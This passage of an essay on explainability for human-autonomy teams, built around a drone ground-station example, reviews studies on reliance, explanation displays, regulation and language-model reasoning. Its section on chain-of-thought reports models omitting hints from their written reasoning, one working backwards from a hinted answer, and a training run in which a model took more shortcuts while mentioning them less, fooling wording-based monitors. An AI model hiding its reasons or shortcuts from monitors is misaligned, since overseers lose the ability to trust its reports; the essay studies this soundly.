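The fuller display raised accuracy, mainly because people agreed with the AI more. They also overrode wrong advice less often, but this drop was statistically clear only when the researchers looked at the effect of adding the separate verdicts, not when they compared all the groups. On these figures, an accepted error would have to do 3.6 times as much harm as a mistaken override for the fuller display to be worse. Even with the fuller display, people scored below the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting all the AI's advice. About two-thirds of all overrides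 were mistakes, so these participants had a lot to gain from simply accepting the advice.

Participants followed the advice more when the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though the experiment was designed so that agreement did not predict whether the overall verdict was right. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions. A ground station could mislead in the same way if it showed two reassuring indicators that both depended on the same faulty radar.

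Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that were right, and report that explanations improved it. Explanations did not improve it under the stricter definition, because people became no better at telling right advice from wrong. A supplier and a critic could therefore quote the same experiment as proof of opposite claims about whether explanations produce appropriate reliance.

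### From appropriate reliance to a safer team

If an operator followed the planner whenever it was right, and only then, the team should be safer, other things being equal. But explanations take attention that the operator may need elsewhere, and an operator who knows that a route is wrong may still not know which route is right.

Paleja and colleagues' second study shows the effect on attention. Thirty people, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built a house with the robot, which gathered and crafted materials but could not build. The researchers told participants to finish as quickly as possible, and later divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" based on how fast they had built the same house alone.

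Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation, but the decision trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also showed the robot's guesses about what they were doing. The researchers suggest that experts could already anticipate the robot, so reading the explanations only took time. The split between novices and experts is rough, because the study had 30 participants and divided them after the fact. Participants overall rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations, even though the trees made neither group faster, so users' preferences would have been a poor guide for a supplier choosing a display.

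Measuring speed and accuracy also doesn't show who feels responsible for a decision. In experiments on morally sensitive situations, Verhagen found signs that people take on more moral responsibility when a software agent explains the possible consequences.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of team performance across many tasks. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

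In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

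This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call that finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Compliance alone would also produce these gains, since people who agree more often with a stronger AI will outperform people working without one. The pooled results therefore give little reason to think that adding explanations makes a team better than its best member.

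### Explanations that people can check

These results mostly concern explanations that argue for an answer. Defenders of explanation can reply that people need explanations they can check. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best predictor of people's reliance is whether they can verify a claim for themselves.

One of Bansal and colleagues' tasks supports this. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, whereas on beer reviews and logic questions it reduced their accuracy in such cases. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on reviews that most people judged correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

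For the diversion, "the contact's heading is 140 degrees" is easier to check than "contact: 60 per cent", because the operator can compare the heading with another sensor. If checkable explanations raised overrides of wrong advice from 50 to 70 per cent, and the operator still accepted 90 per cent of right advice, the team would be right in 76.5 + 10.5 = 87 per cent of cases, and accepted errors would fall to 4.5 per cent. The team would be more accurate than with the persuasive explanations and would accept fewer than half as many errors.

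People may also need to find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten had given participants the correct answers as they went along. Teams tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone when people had both explanations and this feedback (*g* = 0.3, an uncertain estimate), but did worse than that when people had explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31).

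None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so the difference could have other causes. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after each answer whether it was right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence display. Feedback alone is evidently not enough to make explanations help, though it may be necessary.

After each diversion, a ground station could easily provide some feedback by replaying the contact's actual track against the original route and showing how close the aircraft would have come to it. The replay would be misleading if the contact had changed course because of the diversion, but it would give operators some idea of when the planner diverts the aircraft unnecessarily.

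Explaining a machine's limits may also help. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved joint performance on a dynamic control task. Such a task resembles flying more than pricing a car does.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and its reliability and those that make people weigh the evidence themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people stop and think before they accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

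Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment supports the same conclusion. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of every flat before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. People with the readable model corrected its big mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had noticed the unusual flats before the model's figures could distract them. However, the researchers had also shortened the training and mixed the unusual flats in with the others instead of showing them last, so the early estimates may not explain the whole improvement.

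Deciding first does not protect people who give up their judgement too easily. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study also decided before they used the explanations, but those with the chat assistant kept only 11 per cent of their correct first judgements when the software was wrong.

Making people doubt an AI's answer is not enough if they can't find the right one themselves. Bansal and colleagues showed people the evidence for a second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. By contrast, Palod and colleagues found that arguments on both sides led people to accept fewer wrong answers, though the study's groups were small.

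Thinking first also takes time. In the example of a late radar contact, the redesigned display left the operator 5 of the 15 seconds, which is not enough to plan a route independently. Designers could have the system ask for the operator's own judgement when the turn is still several minutes away and skip this step when the turn is urgent. The system could also ask on a sample of ordinary proposals to keep the operator in practice.

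### When the person knows something the machine does not

An operator can add the most when they have information the planner lacks. The 2024 meta-analysis indirectly supports this. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

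The same thing happened on a small scale in the flat-price experiments. One of the unusual flats was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without a model estimated its price better than people who had one. They could see that the combination was strange, but the model could not take that into account. For ordinary flats, people did better with the model.

This suggests giving each partner the part of the task it does better. *AutoAnalysis* found that teams with some division of labour did better relative to their stronger member than teams without it, though this result is also exploratory. Only three experiments in the earlier meta-analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

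At the ground station, the planner is probably better than the operator at calculating whether two tracks will cross, but the operator may have heard on the radio who is flying the contact. A useful explanation would show which facts the planner lacked when it chose the route. The message "Contact unidentified: do you know who it is?" takes about two seconds to read and prompts the operator for information only they can supply.

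## Language models that act, explain and present

Asking the operator to identify the contact helps only if the ground station can use a reply such as "That's the survey helicopter, and it lands in two minutes." A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can turn such a reply into data for the planner. It could also put the planner's reasons into words, answer questions about them, or choose the route itself.

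A single language model can choose a route, explain the choice and decide how to present the explanation, all in one stretch of text. This makes the model, explanation and interface harder to tell apart, and it leaves engineers no separate explanation to check before the operator hears it.

The model and the explanation can also overlap. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each step becomes input to the next. This text is part of the calculation and also appears to explain it. By contrast, a reason that the model writes after issuing a command cannot have influenced that command. A similar overlap makes language models hard to place in the survey by Kong and colleagues, which assigns text and speech to the explanation layer but covers language models that generate explanations in its chapter on model explainability.

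In a human-autonomy team, a language model can put another system's decision into words, or make the decision and explain it.

### Putting a planner's decision into words

If a conventional planner chooses the southern route and a language model gives the operator the reason, the content passes through five steps.

| Step | What it should pass on | How content gets lost or invented |
|---|---|---|
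| The planner picks a route | Southern route for Aircraft 3 | An old storm position makes the route itself wrong |
| An explainer finds the cause | Without the contact, the planner would stay on course | The explainer still runs an earlier version of the planner |
| Software assembles a record | Contact unidentified, crosses in 90 seconds, heading uncertain | The record has no field for uncertainty |
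| The language model writes a sentence | "Turning south. Unidentified contact crosses in 90 seconds, heading uncertain." | It writes "hostile" for "unidentified", or drops "heading uncertain" |
| The interface speaks the sentence | All of it, in time to act | Another alert cuts it off after "Turning south" |

If the supplier skips the explainer, the language model has only a route and a map, and has to guess the reason.

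An engineer can catch the invented "hostile" by comparing the sentence with the record. Omissions are harder to catch, because every short message leaves something out. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts a message must always contain, such as the age of the weather data.

Language models can also translate the operator's words for the machine. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built a system that translates in both directions and tested it in simulations and with a very small quadrotor. A language model translates the operator's command into a formal notation that can express conditions such as "always avoid this area" or "reach that point within 60 steps". A separate filter splits the translation into parts and calculates whether the vehicle can satisfy each one from its starting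 position. If it can't, the filter rejects the mission and passes the impossible part back to the language model, which writes a request for the operator to change the command.

In one simulated mission, a school bus had to reach three pick-up points between 8:30 and 9:00. The mission was impossible because an obstacle and a school zone closed until 9:00 together blocked access to one of the points. The filter rejected the mission. When the researchers asked three language models whether it was feasible, GPT-4o answered that it was, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 answered that it might be. GPT-4o's reasoning correctly stated the closing time and that the pick-up point lay outside the zone, but did not consider how the bus would get there.

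The models' translations, which Choi and colleagues print in full, contain other mistakes. GPT-4o's version barred the bus from a construction zone for the first 26 steps, although the model also wrote that construction would not start until the next day. Llama 4's version required the bus to visit the points in a fixed order that nobody had requested.

The filter can't catch these mistakes because it checks the mission as translated. An invented condition could make it reject a possible mission, and a dropped one could make it approve an unsafe mission. The operator therefore needs to see a readable translation before the machine acts. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter checks each part separately and may miss conflicts between parts. The three models are now old, and one impossible mission is too few to estimate an error rate, so the test mainly illustrates how a fluent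 and mostly accurate paragraph can reach the wrong conclusion.

In another test, the researchers inserted a condition that required the vehicle to be in two places at once. The filter identified the condition as impossible. The language model then wrote that the two areas were far apart and suggested visiting them separately. The filter had not established that reason; the language model supplied it from its information about the map. An operator reading the message could not tell which part the filter had verified.

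### When the model explains its own choice

When a language model itself flies the aircraft or chooses the route, there is no separate planner's record to compare with its explanation. Many researchers rely instead on the model's written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, published between April 2024 and June 2025. In an estimated 21.7 per cent, the central claims depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model had computed. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 14 out of 37.

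Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Changing a step should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend only on the steps. The steps should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They first note that soundness is not strictly required, but then count all four conditions as jointly necessary. It would be better to leave soundness out, because a faithful account of a miscalculation has to include the mistake.

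Researchers often test whether an explanation includes every important cause by adding a cause themselves, such as the hint "the answer is C" in a test question. They select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

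A model's written reasoning can also include steps it made up to reach a hinted answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

Many models now produce two texts, a long private chain of reasoning and a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the two in 12 openly available models. Young gave the models 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key, and analysed the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to.

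| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The hint appeared only in the private reasoning in 19.6 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint.

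Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including common ones such as "source" and "pattern". A long chain of reasoning may contain these words by chance, which could exaggerate the gap. The detection method also affects which hints seem to produce the least faithful reasoning. In the keyword search, models acknowledged the professor's opinion most often. However, *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study that used a language model to judge the same data, found that hints involving social pressure produced the least faithful reasoning.

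### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, because any account in words of a large computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting models reason at greater length raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also showed that a hint could change the answer by changing the written steps, even if no step mentioned it, so in those cases the steps did help to produce the answer.

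Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable degree of it is dangerous. They also agree that reasoning can be faithful without describing every internal calculation. The remaining disagreement is largely about which omissions matter, which depends on what the reader has to decide.

Suppose the mission log contains an outdated note that the southern sector is clear. The model reads it, writes several sensible steps comparing the two routes without mentioning the note, and chooses south. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, the reasoning could be faithful, because the steps led to the choice. But the operator needs to know about the note, and may know that it is out of date. A larger reasoning budget might lead the model to mention it, but an operator with 15 seconds can't read a longer text.

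### What happens when training targets the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can become less informative if developers train the model to make that reasoning look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

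Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail about the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61 per cent less common. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google had removed this visibility of the reasoning, the wording stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

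Google therefore avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, according to extracts in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a newsletter commentary. The supplier of a ground station could create the same pressure less obviously by training a model on operators' ratings of its explanations. The model would learn to write reasons that operators like, whether or not they had anything to do with its choices.

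Written reasoning can mislead software as well as people. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, for violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained why the model did worse when it saw the reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning revealed some problems that the actions alone did not. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which is a reason not to rely only on a related model to check a language model that flies aircraft.

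### Fluent explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how the details that come with a language model's answer affect readers. They use "explanation" to mean support for the answer, which need not reflect how the model reached it. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and treated contradictions as a warning sign.

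The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared its responses in advance and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

Explanations led people to rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking fewer questions would be a drawback at a ground station, where a follow-up question may be the operator's best chance of finding a fault.

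Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied less on those wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. Because the researchers did not plant the contradictions and there were only three, something else about those responses may have contributed. The finding is still a reason not to remove inconsistencies from an explanation. If the radar and the camera disagree about a contact, a language model asked for a clear summary may report only one reading, and the operator loses the sign that something is wrong.

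In a ground station, the source for a sentence would be the radar track or weather report behind it. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which people rarely clicked on links, and an operator with several aircraft will have even less time to click. The display could instead highlight the track on the map while the voice mentions the contact.

Conversation may make over-reliance worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' drone study, the chat assistant misled people more often than the dashboard did.

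### One speaker, three places to fail

A critic could argue that the distinction between model explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces no longer describes these systems. The operator questions a single system and trusts or distrusts it as a whole. The supplier may be unable to replace the explanation component without replacing the model, because they are the same network. In Google's training run, for example, a penalty that affected the text changed a system that also acted. If a chain of thought is part of the calculation, even the line between the model and the explanation becomes unclear.

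The operator deals with a single language model, and the system is built that way, but acting, explaining and presenting can still fail separately. Suppose the model has diverted an aircraft, and the operator hears "Turning south to keep clear of the contact."

| What happened | What failed |
|---|---|
| The model turned because of the contact, whose track it had read correctly | Nothing |
| The model turned because of the contact, but had misread its track | The model's decision |
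| The model turned because of a fuel reading, and the sentence gives a more likely-sounding reason | The explanation |
| The model turned because of the contact and noted that its heading was uncertain, but the spoken version left this out | The interface |

The sentence is the same in every row, but the remedies differ. Better training might fix the misread track, but not a speech program that cuts sentences short. If a system has a conventional planner and a separate display, an engineer could look for the fault in three places. When one language model acts, explains and presents, the engineer first has to recreate that separation.

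Barez and colleagues give an invented example of misleading written reasoning. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would debug the wrong fault. Investigators of the real crash in Tempe had a log of how the software's labels changed. A generated summary might have left those changes out.

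Language models therefore make the distinction between model explainability, explanations and explainable interfaces harder to see but more useful to engineers and investigators. The distinction can no longer be between separate parts of the system, so it has to be between jobs that somebody can test separately.

### Keeping the layers apart

A ground station can keep the jobs separate by giving the operator several channels and letting the language model write to only one of them:

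- **Measured state:** Ordinary software draws the aircraft, the contact, the fuel and the age of the weather data directly from the instruments.
- **Command:** The route on the map comes from the autopilot, so it shows what the aircraft will do even if the generated text describes something else.
- **Generated text:** The language model's words have their own place on the screen, with a label that identifies them as generated, and each factual phrase points to the measurement behind it.

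With these channels, an operator who hears that the storm is moving north can check the map instead of asking the language model, which might repeat any mistake. Software can also make some of these comparisons. If the sentence gives a contact's distance as eight kilometres and the radar measures three, the ground station can withhold the sentence and show the disagreement.

An operator may ask what would happen under different conditions, such as clear weather. The language model can easily write a plausible answer without testing it, so the ground station should rerun the planning under those conditions and have the language model report the result. If the language model also chose the route, the software has to repeat the run several times and report how often the diversion remained, because the model may answer the same question differently each time.

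The log should keep the inputs, the private reasoning, the command and the words that reached the operator as separate entries. An investigator could then tell whether "heading uncertain" was missing from the reasoning, or was in the reasoning but left out before the message was played over the loudspeaker.

Separate channels take up space and attention, which are already scarce when several aircraft are in the air. An operator who finds the voice convenient may also stop looking at the map. Nor can these channels verify everything in the text. Software can check a distance or position against an instrument, but no instrument measures a language model's reasons for turning south.

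## What to require and test at each layer

No instrument measures the reasons behind a diversion, so the buyer has to test the explanations before the system goes into service. The buyer cannot test a contract clause such as "the planner shall be explainable" because it does not specify a layer.

### One requirement per layer

Kong and colleagues assign each layer to a different profession. The table adds a possible requirement for each layer of the ground station and one for the whole team. The thresholds are invented, and a real buyer would set them based on the risk.

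| Layer | Who is responsible | Requirement | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explainability | Engineers who choose and train the planner | An engineer who did not build the planner, with standard tools and one day, correctly predicts 45 of its proposals in 50 new situations | 30 correct out of 50 |
| Explanation | Data scientists who build the explainer | Running the planner again without the named causes changes the proposal in 95 of 100 cases | The proposal changes in only 70 |
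| Explainable interface | Designers and human factors specialists | Operators with five simulated aircraft can state the reason and the main uncertainty within 10 seconds of an alert, nine times in ten | They need 18 seconds, or press Accept before looking at the reason |
| Team | The buyer, with the supplier | With the display, operators reject more of the planner's mistakes and no more of its sound proposals | They accept more mistakes, even if they work faster |

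The explanation test removes all the named causes together. Otherwise an explanation that correctly named two causes, each sufficient by itself, would fail.

The buyer should also install a new planner, leave the old explainer in place, and check that the display withholds its explanations.

Buyers cannot leave all of this to the supplier. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, makes an organisation that buys an AI system from a third party primarily responsible for ensuring that the system can produce explanations. The guidance concerns decisions about individuals, but its reasoning also applies to human-autonomy teams. Only the buyer knows how many aircraft each operator will supervise, so the supplier cannot choose the 10-second limit alone.

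### Who has to understand

A requirement must also name its audience, because the four classes of user that Kong and colleagues distinguish need different things. For the same diversion, a lay user, such as a landowner who ordered an aerial survey, might need only "Delayed ten minutes to avoid other traffic." The operator needs the contact, the storm and the uncertainty. A developer needs the inputs and the model version, and a regulator needs evidence about thousands of diversions, including the ones that went wrong.

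Developers use explanations to find faults and also build them for everyone else, so an explanation that satisfies its developers may not work for its intended users. In a heart-disease study that Kong and colleagues cite, non-experts were more satisfied with the explanations than experts were, so a supplier who tests with students instead of operators may get overly favorable results.

The four classes leave out deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) and the people its decisions affect. Both groups matter in European law, and both appear in a scheme by Langer and colleagues that Kong and colleagues mention. At the ground station, these groups would include the operator's employer and the pilot of the unidentified contact.

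### Testing the model, the person and the team

Kong and colleagues group tests by whether they evaluate the model, the person or the team. A supplier can run thousands of tests of the model and its explainer overnight. One way to test the explainer is to run it on a planner whose reasons are already known, such as one with twelve written rules. If a rule turned the aircraft because of the contact but the explainer attributes the turn to the storm, the explainer is wrong. A good score is weaker evidence than a failure, because the explainer may do worse on a learned planner.

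Another test checks stability. An engineer moves the contact by ten metres, and if the planner keeps the same route, the stated cause should not change from the contact to the storm. A third test measures speed. Kong and colleagues report that methods that run a network once are faster than methods that rerun it on many altered inputs. If one run of the planner takes 0.2 seconds and an explainer needs 200 runs, the explanation arrives after 40 seconds, too late for an aircraft that must turn within 15.

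Tests of the person can rank explanations differently depending on what they measure. In a study of self-driving cars, explaining the car's intentions raised trust the most, but explaining both intentions and causes gave the best overall understanding. A supplier who measured only trust would have chosen the wrong version for an operator who has to catch mistakes.

Tests of the team should run over several sessions, because a new display may slow people down on the first day and help them by the tenth.

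Passing one family of tests does not predict the result in the next. The MCAS rule would have passed any test of the model, but the pilots never received it. A good team result can also mask faults in the layers below. If the planner is right 98 per cent of the time and operators accept every proposal, the team scores 98 per cent even if the explainer picks its causes at random. DARPA's evaluation framework, as Gunning and Aha present it, therefore includes artificial decision tasks that test what the user has understood. For the ground station, testers could plant mistakes in the planner's proposals and count how many the operators catch.

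### Removing one layer at a time

When a human-autonomy team does badly, the buyer needs to know which layer to repair. DARPA asked its research teams to compare four conditions: a full explanation of every decision, a partial explanation, no explanation, and a control in which people used a good system that could not explain its decisions. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | Right decisions per 100 | What changed from the row above |
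|---|---|---|
| Control: the best available planner that cannot explain itself | 84 | |
| No explanation: the new planner with its explanations switched off | 82 | The planner |
| Partial: causes highlighted on the map | 86 | Highlights added |
| Full: highlights and a paragraph of reasons | 79 | Paragraph added |

A buyer who compared only the first and last rows would see that the new system was 5 points worse and might reject it. The steps in between suggest keeping the highlights and dropping the paragraph.

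DARPA's conditions do not show why the paragraph did harm. It might be false, or true but too long to read in time. Two more runs could distinguish these causes. In the first, the simulator pauses while the operator reads. If the score recovers, the interface is at fault. In the second, engineers replace the paragraph with one of the same length that they have checked by rerunning the planner. If the score recovers, the explainer is at fault. If neither run helps, operators may find the paragraph persuasive enough to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

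Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. With 400 decisions in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between two of these scores is about 5 points, so only the 7-point drop from the paragraph would exceed it. A 2-point margin would take about 2,700 decisions per condition. The actual number would be higher because decisions by the same operator resemble each other.

Experiments like these also come late, when a system already exists. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for failures at the design stage. Analysts draw the steps that the person and the machine each take, mark every point where information passes between them, and ask how each exchange could fail. In the worked example, a hypothetical assistant recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers.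 Its recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand.

The analysts then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its consequences. A baffling recommendation might come from data at the edge of what the designers planned for, or from a model that reacts strongly to small changes. Its consequences depend on the controller, who may stop looking at the recommendations or start following them without understanding them. This helps the analysts repair the right layer. If a route planner proposes a diversion whenever a contact comes within five kilometres, and a contact hovers around that distance, the proposal will flicker on the screen and may look like a display fault. The better repair is in the planner, which could propose the diversion at five kilometres and cancel it only beyond seven.

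### An explainability score with no people in it

Tests with operators are slow and expensive, so an automatic score is tempting. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that responds to attacks on computer networks and gives each decision an "Explainability-Transparency Score" between 0 and 1. Two learned policies consider each alert. One earns rewards mainly for stopping attacks, and the other mainly for preventing needless disruption, such as cutting off a healthy computer. The score is a weighted average:

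score = *w*₁ × clarity + *w*₂ × completeness + *w*₃ × confidence

Clarity is high when a few inputs account for most of the recommendation and small changes to the inputs do not change the ranking of the possible actions. Completeness is high when the system met many similar situations in training, takes varied actions in nearby situations, and has attributions that cover a diverse set of inputs. Confidence is high when one action clearly beats the others and the two policies agree.

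Some of these ingredients conflict. Concentrating the attribution on a few inputs raises clarity but tends to lower completeness. A policy that switches between actions in similar situations loses clarity but can gain as much in completeness.

No part of the score depends on what appears on the screen or on who reads it. The score would stay the same if the explanation were in a language the analyst could not read, or if the panel were blank. It mostly measures whether the system is in a familiar situation and whether its two policies agree. That is useful to know, but it is a property of the model, so "decision reliability" would be a more accurate name. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe the score as a proxy for the system's internal reliability, and they want later studies to measure how long analysts take to decide, how often they override the system and how hard they have to think.

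The score also determines whether a person gets involved. The system may carry out high-scoring actions by itself but passes low-scoring ones to a human. Nobody therefore has to read the explanations for the decisions it rates as best explained before it acts on them.

The experiments used recorded network traffic and no human participants. The system wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases as attacks, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other detectors, which is evidence about detection. The score was higher when the evidence was strong and the policies agreed, but part of that relationship was built in because policy agreement is one of the score's inputs.

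A route planner with such a score could be confidently wrong about the frozen weather feed. A storm shown at its old position looks like any storm in the training data, so both policies would steer around it. Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but hold that researchers have to run experiments with people to assess how well explanations help them.

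### What the aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides explainability by audience in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). Operational explainability is for the people using a system, while development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators. Both groups should get understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail, on how the application produces its results. End users should also get it with "appropriate timing".

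EASA's framework places development explainability with the assurance of the AI itself, alongside data recording for accident investigations, and operational explainability with human factors. Development explainability mostly covers the model layer, and operational explainability covers the interface layer. Explanations fall under both, so one check can be missed. Engineers may check that they can explain the planner, and human factors specialists may check that operators understand the sentence on the screen, while nobody checks that the sentence matches the planner. The word "reliable" in the operational definition could cover that check, but a buyer should assign it to a named person.

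Good explanations alone will not get every system approved. In the 2024 paper, EASA planned at first to accept supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) only outside the most critical functions. It left reinforcement learning, a natural way to train a route planner, for a later issue.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons over explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability. The post also describes remote oversight in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert.

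Concept papers are not binding. Binding requirements would come through the detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying this proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

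In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) also suggested questions for regulators. Several would suit the buyer of a ground station, who could ask what the system should not be used for, whether the role expected of the human is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the organisation will notice that performance is getting worse. EASA warned in the same paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

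### Three articles for three audiences

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has three provisions that people often group together as explainability rules, although each serves a different audience.

- Article 13 requires the designers of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limits. Much of this is documentation. A good manual could go a long way towards compliance without anything appearing on the operator's screen.
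- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. This addresses the interface, including the functional controls.
- Article 86 gives a person whom certain high-risk decisions significantly affect a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This addresses the explanation, and the recipient is somebody outside the team, usually after the event.

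Article 86 would do little for the operator, because a diversion is not a decision about the operator's rights. It matters more in areas such as credit and recruitment, where data protection law can also require an explanation, as Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out.

The EU AI Act originally set its high-risk requirements to start in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

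For a civil ground station the aviation timetable matters more, because Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to remote-control equipment for uncrewed aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires the Commission to take the same set of requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to those requirements, so the duties in Articles 13 and 14 will apply to the route planner through EASA.

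### Ships that cite the rule

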